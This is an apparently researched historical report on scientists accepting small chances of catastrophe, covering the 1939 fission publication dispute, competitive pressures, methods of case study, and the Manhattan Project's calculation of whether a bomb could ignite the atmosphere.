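# When researchers accepted a small chance of catastrophe: episodes from 1939 to 2026 and the part competition played

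## What does it mean to accept a small chance of catastrophe?

Since 1939 scientists and engineers have several times gone ahead with work that they, or their critics, thought had a small chance of doing enormous harm. Physicists built nuclear weapons, NASA brought rock and dust back from the Moon, biologists spliced genes between species and later made influenza viruses that could pass through the air between mammals, and companies now build artificial intelligence systems while their own executives warn of human extinction. In many of these episodes an enemy state, another laboratory or a competing firm was working on the same thing, or seemed to be. Competition may have led people to take chances they would otherwise have refused, but it is hard to tell from the historical record whether it did.

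The best-known case is the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb. Physicists had considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere, and the test went ahead after they judged that it very probably would not. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) treats the test as the one striking precedent for the choice that AI companies now face, because the people in charge risked everything on the planet without being certain it was safe.

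### Low odds and very large harms

A tail risk is an unlikely outcome whose harm is so large that it can dominate a decision. The name refers to the thin ends, or tails, of a probability curve, where rare extremes lie. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of a region, a pandemic or the whole world. A reactor accident can ruin a region, an escaped virus could kill millions of people in many countries, and a burning atmosphere would have killed everyone.

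Expected loss is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the harm it would do. Take a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive:

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 lives

Häggström does this calculation for the release of a single AI model and calls the result "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

An "expected" 8,000 deaths is an average over many imagined repetitions of a gamble that could go wrong only once, and by far the most likely outcome is that no one dies. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) still defends using the figure, based on two common principles of risk analysis. People normally prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss, and a disaster that kills many people at once is at least as bad for society as the same number of separate deaths. If both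 hold, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people is at least as bad as the certain death of 8,000. One can therefore check an intuition about a tiny probability by asking whether anyone would approve the project if it were certain to kill the expected number of people.

Not everyone accepts multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by its harm. Kent reports that Alvaro de Rújula, who led a panel on collider safety for the European physics laboratory CERN, called it "absurd". Häggström is more sympathetic but hesitates to rely on it, because decision theorists still disagree about how to treat a very small probability of a very large harm. For example, crossing a street has some minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a world war, but nobody stays at home for that reason. He gives the 8,000 deaths serious weight but does not think they settle the matter alone.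 A simpler objection is that expected loss leaves out the benefits. Kent answers that benefits may justify a risk but cannot make it negligible, and that people who call a risk negligible have not shown that the benefits outweigh it.

Safety reports often give an upper bound, a value that someone argues the probability does not exceed. Readers easily confuse this with an estimate, which is a judgement of what the probability actually is. One group of physicists argued from the observed rate of exploding stars that a new collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, had less than a 1 in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth over ten years. That argument is consistent with a true probability of zero, and Kent thinks zero is the right answer if current physics is correct. But he says that someone who relies on the bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the probability were exactly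 that high. With the 6 billion people then alive, the expected loss would be 120 lives, and he doubts that any government would have authorised a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. The reasoning behind the number may also be wrong, a risk known as argument failure.

Small risks add up when people take them repeatedly. Häggström's example is an extinction risk of 2 per cent for each new AI model. A person might accept that once, but the same reasoning would apply to the next model and to every competitor's, and after 35 releases extinction would be more likely than not. One-in-a-million risks add up far more slowly, though a thousand of them still come to about one in a thousand.

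### When nobody can recover

Counting deaths gives every death equal weight, which is reasonable for a disaster whose survivors can rebuild, but much less so for one that leaves no survivors. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture at the University of Tasmania, makes this distinction. Output and population can recover after a recession, a war or a pandemic, but extinction leaves no later generation to repair the damage, so the loss includes all the welfare that would otherwise have followed.

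Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three cases: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the gap in badness between the two wars was much greater than the gap between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1 per cent could have gone on to a history far longer than humanity's so far. Most people think the opposite. Bostrom calculates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length are still to come. A one-in-a-million chance of losing those lives is an expected loss of 10 billion. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the expected loss would be about 8,000.

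That jump depends on a contested premise. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and nobody is harmed by never coming to exist. Someone who holds this view can still think extinction terrible, but for the sake of the living. Kent is inclined to count future lives fully but concedes that he does not know whether most people would. Häggström has come to think the argument about future lives is an impractical detour, since the deaths of everyone now living are reason enough for caution. The argument bears only on harms that would end humanity or permanently cripple it, so it adds little when the harm is a regional disaster or a pandemic from which the world recovers.

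### Who bears the cost

Suppose a thousand people run a project with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The expected loss is about 8,000 lives, and their own share of it is a thousandth of one life. Almost all of the loss falls on people who had no part in the decision and will see little of the reward. Even if the thousand sincerely want to stay alive, their self-interest will restrain them far less than the danger warrants. The Australian Treasury lecture makes the same observation about firms and states at the technological frontier, which capture much of the gain and "bear only a fraction of the downside".

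Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) applies the idea to laboratories. Economic theory predicts that when decision-makers do not bear the risk, they will take more of it than is good for society. The paper's example is a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright, in England, which began with badly maintained drains. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent. The outbreak fell well short of a catastrophe, but its costs spread beyond Pirbright. The government paid for the compulsory slaughter of animals, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food.

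Suing afterwards would not solve the problem for larger accidents either. Many universities insure themselves, and none could pay for a pandemic, which makes them what lawyers call "judgment-proof". Farquhar and his co-authors would make laboratories buy liability insurance or pay a charge in advance, so that the price of the research includes its danger. They admit that a global pandemic would cost too much even for the companies that insure insurers.

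Consent is also a difficulty, because nobody can opt out of a burning atmosphere the way a patient can refuse an operation. Häggström does not think medical consent carries over, because giving every person on Earth a veto would stop nearly all large projects. He wants collective, democratic consent instead, and says AI companies do not have it.

### Three kinds of competitive pressure

All this would be true of a project with no competitors. Competition adds pressure, because a project that is slower than its rival stands to lose security, scientific credit or money. This pressure can leave less time for a safety review or bias its conclusion.

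When the rival is a hostile state, delay may mean losing a war. Officials then have a strong reason to set the test date first and fit the review around it, and secrecy keeps out most of the people who might have found a mistake. Reviewers who set out to decide whether a weapon is safe to test may also end up deciding whether testing it is safer than letting the enemy have it first, and it is much easier to answer yes to that question.

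Scientists compete for priority, the credit for being first to publish a discovery. In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) model a scientist deciding how long to let a project mature. Every extra month improves the result but raises the chance that someone else publishes first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so scientists rush them the most. Data from a public archive of protein structures, which has objective measures of quality, fit the model. Structures with more potential drew more competition, and scientists finished them faster and less well. The rushed structures were worse but not dangerous. However, a safety check also takes time and earns no priority, so it is reasonable to fear that the same pressure would reduce the time spent on it. Credit can also bias a review if the only experts are colleagues who want to see the experiment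 run. Kent proposes bringing in experts with no stake in whether it runs.

Financial pressure comes from launch dates, investors and patents. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, some scholars have long worried that patent law encourages inventors to file early and refine less because it rewards the first to file, although the effect has been hard to measure. A company also has little incentive to pay for safety research that would benefit its competitors too. If its own employees do the safety review, they know what a delay would cost the company.

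These pressures overlap. A wartime physicist can worry about both the enemy and his reputation, and a company can present its commercial interest as a matter of national security.

### Four tests

That a rival existed does not prove that it changed anything. People also take risks out of curiosity, or habit, or because they honestly believe the danger is tiny. Four questions help to separate competition from these other explanations:

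1. Did the actors say so?
2. Did a deadline cut safety work?
3. Did behaviour change when the rival left?
4. Did similar groups without a rival act differently?

The answers differ in how much they can prove. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011), a guide to drawing causal conclusions from a single case, classifies evidence by what its presence or absence implies about an explanation. Finding a "smoking gun" confirms an explanation, while not finding one weakens it only somewhat. An explanation must pass a "hoop" test to remain viable, but passing proves little. Collier warns against using the labels rigidly.

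Meeting minutes from the time, recording that managers dropped a safety study because a competitor was close, would be about the strongest evidence historians could find that competition led people to accept a risk. A memoir written thirty years later is much weaker evidence. Blaming competitors makes a decision that turned out badly look better, and people who had a worse motive have every reason to do it. A lack of records does not show that nobody skipped safety work, since few people write down that they did.

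Deadlines are easier to trace, but a deadline shows that competition affected safety work only if the date came from the competition, since budgets and the weather also determine dates. People must also have skipped or shortened an identifiable piece of safety work to meet it. Even without any haste, competition could have led reviewers to accept weaker evidence.

The departure of a rival is the closest thing to an experiment within a single episode. If only the rival drove the work, the work should slow down or stop when the rival goes, so the strongest version of the claim must pass this test. If people carry on, something else could keep them going by then, but the rival may still have mattered at the start, because a large project acquires its own momentum and sometimes a new opponent.

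Hill and Stein again provide a model for the comparison with groups that had no rival. They looked separately at scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publication and priority, and found that the link between a project's promise and hasty, poorer work was weaker among them. This comparison is possible because there are many protein structures to study. There was no second Manhattan Project without an enemy to compare with the first, and the groups available for comparison usually differ in several ways at once.

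Finding that one motive contributed to a decision need not rule out others. In a note added to his article in 2019, Collier points out that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive. Fear of an enemy and scientific interest can both contribute to the same decision.

### Which episodes belong

This report includes episodes that meet three conditions. Someone doing the work, or one of their critics, must have feared a catastrophe at the time. Someone must have had the power to stop or delay the work. And enough documents or testimony must survive to show how the people involved judged the odds.

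Adding a fourth condition, that the people involved went ahead, would spoil the inquiry. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, explains why. Scholars who wanted to know why some poor countries grew fast had studied a handful of successes, such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil. Governments in all of them tightly controlled labour, so the scholars concluded that this control helped growth. When Geddes added the slow-growing countries, the pattern disappeared, because governments there had repressed labour just as often. She writes that people who look only at successes collect half the information they need.

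Someone who examines only the cases in which scientists raced and took the risk will find competition in all of them and blame it. But if researchers who stopped also had close rivals, competition cannot be the whole explanation, and we need to know what held them back. Cases of stopping are not hard to find. A post on the legal forum Verfassungsblog mentions a long list of candidate cases of technological restraint. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone gave up a valuable technology because it would have harmed others. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

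Including such cases reduces the bias without removing it. Geddes recommends a random sample when there are too many cases to study, but that is impossible here because no list of all the relevant decisions exists. A laboratory that quietly drops a dangerous idea leaves far fewer records than one that builds a bomb. The episodes can show how competition worked in particular decisions, but not how often it leads people to take such risks.

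The list also cannot include an experiment that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to add it. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* points out that the same is true of cosmic disasters. However frequent they are, observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far. Our survival of every experiment that risked the whole world is therefore poor evidence that the odds were good.

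## Why did physicists publish the results that made a fission bomb conceivable?

In December 1938 two chemists in Germany, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that a uranium nucleus can split in two when a neutron hits it, a process called fission. Within weeks several physicists saw that fission might lead to a bomb. A European war was becoming likely, and some of them feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. In the spring of 1939 a handful of them tried to persuade every laboratory outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. They came close but failed, though physicists in the United States arranged such a halt a year later.

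### Why the number of neutrons mattered

One splitting nucleus releases very little energy. A bomb needs a vast number of nuclei to split almost at once, and this requires a chain reaction, in which each fission releases new neutrons that split further nuclei. Some of these neutrons escape from the uranium, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. So the outcome depends on a simple product:

new fissions per fission = neutrons released per fission × share of them that cause another fission

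The reaction dies out if the result is below 1 and grows very quickly if it is above 1. When each fission causes two more, about 10<sup>24</sup> nuclei split in the eightieth doubling, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

Someone who read only that fission releases some neutrons could not tell whether a chain reaction could work, because that depended on how many. If each fission released one neutron, any loss would stop the reaction. If it released two, more than half of them would have to cause another fission. Physicists at Columbia University in New York estimated about two in March 1939, which made a chain reaction look only just possible. A team in Paris estimated three to four, which made it look easier than it was. The true figure is about 2.5, so a little over 40 per cent of the neutrons must cause another fission.

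### The attempt at secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York with no job, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933 and urging secrecy since 1935. In January 1939 he took his worries to Columbia, where the leading nuclear physicist was Enrico Fermi, who had just fled Fascist Italy. According to Szilard's reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When Fermi's colleague Isidor Rabi pressed him, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

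On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, a Nobel laureate who was working on fission in Paris with Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski. In the letter, preserved in their correspondence, Szilard warned of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". But he did not ask Joliot to hold anything back. He wrote that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publishing, and that he would cable if they decided to. Although Szilard hoped to slow Joliot down, he also told him that Fermi, a competitor, was doing experiments and might be the first to get reliable results.

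Fermi himself wrote to Joliot two days later. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), the fullest account of the episode, Fermi said he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and asked for help for another Italian refugee. He did not mention secrecy. The French now had good reason to think that he would publish if they waited. When weeks went by without a cable, they assumed that Szilard's idea had come to nothing. "We simply published," Kowarski recalled. Nobody had clearly asked them not to when their first paper, in the issue of *Nature* dated 18 March, reported that fission releases neutrons.

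The Columbia physicists had meanwhile found the same thing. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and he and a colleague, Walter Zinn, saw the neutrons on 3 March. Fermi's separate experiment gave the same result. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, urged Fermi to keep the results secret. Fermi intensely disliked the idea, but said that this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority. He arranged for the journal to hold the papers.

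Then they heard about the French paper. Fermi said there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons. He argued that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot would have to join them, because they would see his results without showing him theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

On 31 March, without waiting for Pegram, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré who was also a friend of Halban, cabled Paris to ask whether Joliot would delay publication too. He also cabled Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist. Blackett and his colleague John Cockcroft promptly agreed to help, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. In Washington, a group at the Carnegie Institution promised to withhold its future papers. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted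 that a fission bomb would work or that secrecy could last, but he went along with the plan, as did the editor of the *Physical Review*. By early April, the French were the main group that had not yet agreed.

Around 5 April the French team cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but had come too late, because American newspapers had been told about the Washington group's neutrons in February. This was a misunderstanding, since those neutrons came out seconds after fission and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this and asked again. Joliot answered that he had studied the question and thought they should publish now. On 7 April, by Weart's dating, his team sent *Nature* its estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and the journal printed it on 22 April.

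Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers came out in mid-April. According to Szilard, a mistaken belief that the results had already leaked partly influenced Pegram. Rabi had concluded this after discovering that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about them, but Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy.

The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, a short official biography, attributes the collapse of the secrecy effort largely to Joliot's refusal to wait. But Fermi had wanted to publish since the first French paper, before anyone asked Joliot to wait. A clear request signed by Fermi in February might have had more effect on Joliot than the April cables did.

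The second French paper quickly prompted action in Britain and Germany. George Thomson decided to warn the British government and start experiments with uranium. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the Germans had held a secret meeting on fission by 29 April. Secrecy would probably have delayed these responses rather than prevented them. Ord points out that after the discovery of fission, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction independently within about a week.

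### Why the French refused

Weart reconstructs the team's reasons largely from later recollections, including testimony that Kowarski gave in 1967. Joliot believed in open science. He and his colleagues also feared that if they kept quiet, someone else would publish and take the credit, and that without it they would struggle to raise money for nuclear power. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. They also thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all.

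Belief in open science is the weakest explanation for publication. Fermi and Bohr held that belief but still agreed to delay publishing. Joliot told Szilard in a letter of 19 April that he accepted the principle of an agreement, and French scientists stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September.

The French sincerely thought a bomb was remote, and they were right about the kind they had in mind, which would have needed tons of ordinary uranium. Francis Perrin, who worked with them, published an estimate in May 1939 of 44 tons, or 13 with a layer around the uranium to reflect neutrons back. Nobody had seriously considered separating out uranium-235, the rare form that splits most readily. When Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls considered it in Britain in early 1940, they estimated that a bomb would need only "a pound or two". Bohr and Fermi also doubted that a bomb was near,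 so this belief cannot explain why the French alone refused to withhold their results. It made publishing seem to carry little risk, so the French decided for more ordinary reasons.

The explanation best supported by evidence from the time is that the French distrusted the pact. Joliot wrote on 19 April that laboratories Szilard had not reached were also working on the problem, and that journals and newspapers had already explained how much energy it might release. He argued that an agreement would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question. The French also doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay private, so even a pact that everyone kept might not have kept the results from Germany.

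Joliot called these his only reasons, but he was writing a courteous letter to a man he had just turned down, so the fact that he didn't mention credit or money proves little. Kowarski's account of the fear of being eclipsed is easier to believe because it is unflattering, although he gave it nearly thirty years later.

The race was close. Lew Kowarski said in a 1964 interview (published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Lew Kowarski's Interview*) that one of the French team's two experiments gave its result eight days before Fermi's and the other eight days after. Weart thinks the French had very likely seen an American news release that wrongly described their first paper as confirming the Washington group's work. They may have felt they were already losing credit.

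It is harder to judge whether money played a part. Kowarski recalled patent applications and early agreements about future industrial work with Union Minière, the company that supplied uranium from the Belgian Congo. The team plainly had commercial hopes, but he gave no date for the agreements, so they may have come after the refusal.

Fear of losing priority, combined with distrust of the pact, probably explains most of the decision. A team that wanted credit stood to lose it if another laboratory broke the pact, so the less it trusted the pact, the more reason it had to worry. Ord says that Fermi and Joliot had a conflict of interest, since both wanted to publish their own discoveries. That is fair, but Fermi faced the same competition and was willing to hold back his paper until the French published. Competition therefore did not make publication inevitable, but it did mean that one team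 could end the secrecy for everybody, a problem now known as the unilateralist's curse.

### Credit without publication

The organisers had anticipated the priority problem. In his cables, Weisskopf proposed that physicists send papers to journals as usual, but that the journals delay printing them until it was certain that no harm would follow. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results in manuscript.

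Publishing a scientific paper normally establishes who found something first and makes the finding public. The proposal would let physicists establish priority without making their findings public. A journal would record the date it received a paper, and the author could later use that date as proof. Meanwhile, the people most able to build on the work would still see it, so research could continue.

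The French knew about this offer when they refused. It protected credit fully only if everyone joined. If a laboratory outside the agreement published the same result, people would credit that laboratory with the discovery, and a dated manuscript held by an editor would not correct this until much later. An unpublished manuscript would also do little to help a team impress investors.

Delaying publication would have been hardest on young physicists, who needed papers to establish their reputations. Szilard came to see this. After the 1939 attempt to delay publication failed, he suggested to the American government's new uranium committee that physicists who held back papers before they were well known should get extra salary. The committee did almost nothing about secrecy. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists could censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

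### Why it worked in 1940

By then Szilard had withheld a long paper in which he calculated that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably work. Albert Einstein, who was helping him, let the White House know that the paper would be published unless someone held it back, and Szilard hoped this threat would push the government into funding the research.

Graphite mattered because a reactor using ordinary uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so they are more likely to split uranium-235. A good moderator absorbs hardly any of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured the absorption in graphite and found it extremely small. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. But this time Pegram sided with Szilard, and Fermi kept the figure secret.

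Later that year German scientists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet physicists published accurate graphite measurements in a prominent journal and the Germans do not seem to have noticed. A paper by Fermi would have been harder to miss. The secrecy may well have helped, but nobody can show that it decided the outcome.

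In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper he had written for the *Physical Review*. In it he argued that uranium-238, which makes up almost all natural uranium, would turn into a new element inside a reactor, and that this element, later named plutonium, would probably undergo fission. Without realising it, Turner had described what proved to be the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper, partly by implying that an official effort to withhold such work was under way.

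There was no such effort yet, and on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley on the first step of the same process. They had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist on a National Research Council committee, was already writing to journal editors, asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would approve the harmless ones and show the sensitive ones only to a limited group. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks Breit controlled what American physicists published on fission, with no government involvement and well over a year before the country entered the war.

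Several things had changed since the previous spring. German troops were overrunning France, which made the danger real. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". The French had found it hard to take a pact seriously when two refugees proposed it, whereas Breit had the backing of a national scientific body when he wrote to editors. A few editors could also stop nearly every important American physics paper.

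An American who withheld results was also less likely to lose priority to a rival in Paris, because British, French and German scientists had been withholding their fission work since September 1939. It is unclear how much the Americans knew about this. In April 1940 Szilard was still writing to Joliot to ask whether he had changed his policy.

These changes came so close together that it is hard to say which mattered most. But competition had encouraged physicists to publish in 1939, when their rivals were other laboratories, and it now encouraged silence because the rival was Germany. Fear of Germany would also soon lead many of these physicists to build the bomb.

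Ord writes that in 1940 the Soviets noticed that the names of prominent physicists and chemists had begun to disappear from the journals, and concluded that the Americans must be developing a bomb.

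## How did the Manhattan Project decide that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of theoretical physicists met at Berkeley to work out whether an atomic bomb was practical. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the bomb's heat might start nuclear reactions in the air that would spread around the world. His colleagues had a rough answer within hours and a better one by the first test, in July 1945. But the most detailed calculation available to historians dates from August 1946, a year after the test, and it ends with a call for more work.

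The bomb would work by fission, but Teller was worried about fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which powers the Sun. Nuclei repel one another because they all carry a positive charge, so they normally fuse only at enormous temperatures, when they move fast enough to collide. A fission bomb would be far hotter than anything people had made. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei give off energy when they fuse. If each fusion heated the nearby nitrogen enough to cause at least one more, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone.

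### The Berkeley meeting

Robert Oppenheimer led the meeting. His assistant, Robert Serber, recalled in *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992) that everyone considered the fission bomb more or less settled and wanted to talk about something more interesting. Teller hoped to use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and make a much larger explosion. He came in each morning with a new idea, and overnight Hans Bethe, who had worked out how fusion powers the Sun, would show what was wrong with it.

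The question about the air grew out of this plan. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by the science writer John Horgan, includes a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled Teller's reasoning that if the heat of a bomb could ignite a large vessel of deuterium, it might ignite nitrogen too.

Oppenheimer called this "a terrible possibility" and went to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Oppenheimer took a train from Berkeley and Compton drove him from the station to a holiday house on Otsego Lake in Michigan. Compton later wrote that they decided they needed further experiments to be sure the air was safe. *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, a popular account in Nautilus, wrongly dates the trip to July 1943 and starts it from Los Alamos, the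 New Mexico laboratory where physicists built the bomb. Bethe and Serber both place these events in 1942, before Los Alamos opened.

Meanwhile, Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". He thought that Teller agreed very quickly, and Oppenheimer as soon as he got back. Serber said it was a question "only for a few hours", and that Oppenheimer's mistake was to mention it to Compton on the telephone. Both accounts may be true, since Oppenheimer telephoned Compton to arrange his visit.

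Accounts of the episode have become shorter over the years. *The Los Alamos Primer* (Spivey, 2023), an article in the laboratory's own magazine, quotes a Los Alamos scientist who said that Bethe went away and came back an hour later with the word "rubbish". Bethe himself said in 1982 that he had not believed the idea from the first minute. These are recollections from decades later. In a comment included in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), the historian Alex Wellerstein points out that Bethe was by then tired of a question on which he had been right. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was playing down both the effort that went into the problem and the concern that remained in 1945.

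### From Berkeley to the Trinity test

At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, a physicist who had also been at Berkeley. Bethe thought Konopinski's calculations were much better than his own and said that they "put the question really at rest". Historians are not certain what the calculations contained at the time of the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report on the subject in 1943, but it remains unpublished, so historians cannot compare it with the 1946 report.

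One letter suggests that Teller was less certain in 1945 than Bethe remembered. That October he wrote to Enrico Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air. He added that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists had relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". The letter is good evidence because he wrote it only three months after the test. But Teller was trying to win support for the hydrogen bomb, and exaggerating the earlier uncertainty would have made the new weapon look safer.

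Before the test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe described this as a joke to relieve the tension, and said that a few people may have accepted. His own only worry was that the initiator, a part he had helped to design, might fail and leave them with a dud. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the chief organisers of wartime science, was also watching and expected a quick flash. When the light went on for seconds, he first thought that the atmosphere really had caught fire, as people had joked a few minutes earlier. Conant was a chemist and had not done the calculations, so his alarm shows that the idea had spread well beyond the theorists, but it is weak evidence about what they believed.

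Competition with Germany did not obviously shorten the checking. The theorists raised the problem three years before anyone had a bomb to explode, and work on the design could safely continue while they studied it. Nautilus reports that Compton and Oppenheimer chose to continue because they feared a German bomb. The risky decision was to go ahead with the explosion in 1945, when nobody had made the obvious measurement of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke note that without such data the physicists could not call ignition impossible. Wartime haste may explain why the measurement was missing, but neither Bethe nor Serber said so. The theorists could also manage without it by assuming the worst case in their calculations.

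### How the 1946 calculation works

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, which Los Alamos numbered LA-602. They compared two rates. Burning can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy to its surroundings. They called the ratio between the two the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

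The hot air cools and the reaction dies out if the ratio is above 1, but the reaction might sustain itself if the ratio falls below 1. Where the three physicists were unsure of a quantity, they chose the value that made ignition easier.

The physicists began with the energy that reactions between nitrogen nuclei would release. Two nuclei can react in several ways, and the most dangerous produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Some of the other reactions release less, but the physicists assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV. They excluded one that releases more, in which the two nuclei merge, because it is rare and its energy would escape as gamma rays.

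They also needed to know how often the nuclei would react. Physicists express this as a cross-section, the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another, measured in barns (1 barn is 10<sup>-24</sup> square centimetres). The report uses 2 barns, roughly the full size of the colliding nuclei, as if they reacted every time they touched. The nearest measurements available, for neutrons and alpha particles striking nitrogen, peaked at about an eighth of a barn. The most pessimistic version of the calculation used 2 barns even for slow nuclei, which electrical repulsion would nearly always keep apart. A more realistic version made reactions rare at low energies.

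One can repeat the pessimistic calculation for a temperature of 10 MeV, which is about 116 billion kelvin. (Temperature measures the average energy of particles, so physicists often give it in the same unit.) Air holds about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, and at this temperature two of them approach each other at about 1.9 × 10<sup>9</sup> centimetres per second on average. Each reaction uses up two nuclei, so the energy gained per nucleus is:

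½ × (4 × 10<sup>19</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>-24</sup>) × (1.9 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 17.7 ≈ 1.3 million MeV per second

The reacting air loses energy through its electrons. Fast nuclei from each reaction first share their energy with other nuclei, which slowly pass some of it to the surrounding electrons. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off X-rays, a process called bremsstrahlung. Air is so transparent to these X-rays that they carry their energy away instead of heating the air nearby.

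At every temperature the physicists examined, more energy would have been lost through radiation than gained from fusion, but the margin varied greatly. Yiu (2020), in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, reports that at 11 billion kelvin, or about 1 MeV, the gains are only a thousandth of the losses. Few nuclei at that temperature have enough energy to overcome their repulsion. As the temperature rises, many more do, and fusion increases faster than radiation. Just above 10 MeV, the safety factor (the ratio of losses to gains) falls to about 1.6. For each nucleus, the electrons would radiate roughly 2.1 million MeV per second, while fusion would supply 1.3 million.

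The margin of 1.6 would have disappeared if the true cross-section had been 3.2 barns instead of 2. Wellerstein notes that the three physicists found the margin uncomfortably low, given how much they did not know. But a bomb briefly reaches only tens of millions of degrees, thousands of times cooler than a temperature of 10 MeV.

They also looked at hydrogen, because an explosion over the ocean could raise clouds of steam. They found that reactions between hydrogen and nitrogen nuclei would not add significantly to the energy.

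### How large a bomb it would take

A very small region of air could not start a fire even at 10 MeV, because the fast particles from each reaction would fly out into the cold air around it. The physicists estimated that a bomb would have to heat a sphere about 57 metres in radius. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce:

| Quantity | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Volume of the sphere | 776,000 cubic metres |
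| Nuclei in it | 4 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| Electrons in it | 3 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Energy to heat the nuclei to 10 MeV (15 MeV each) | 6 × 10<sup>32</sup> MeV |
| Energy to heat the electrons, which stay much cooler | 1.5 × 10<sup>32</sup> MeV |
| Energy from the complete fission of 1 kilogram | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> MeV |
| Fissile material needed | 1.5 million kilograms |

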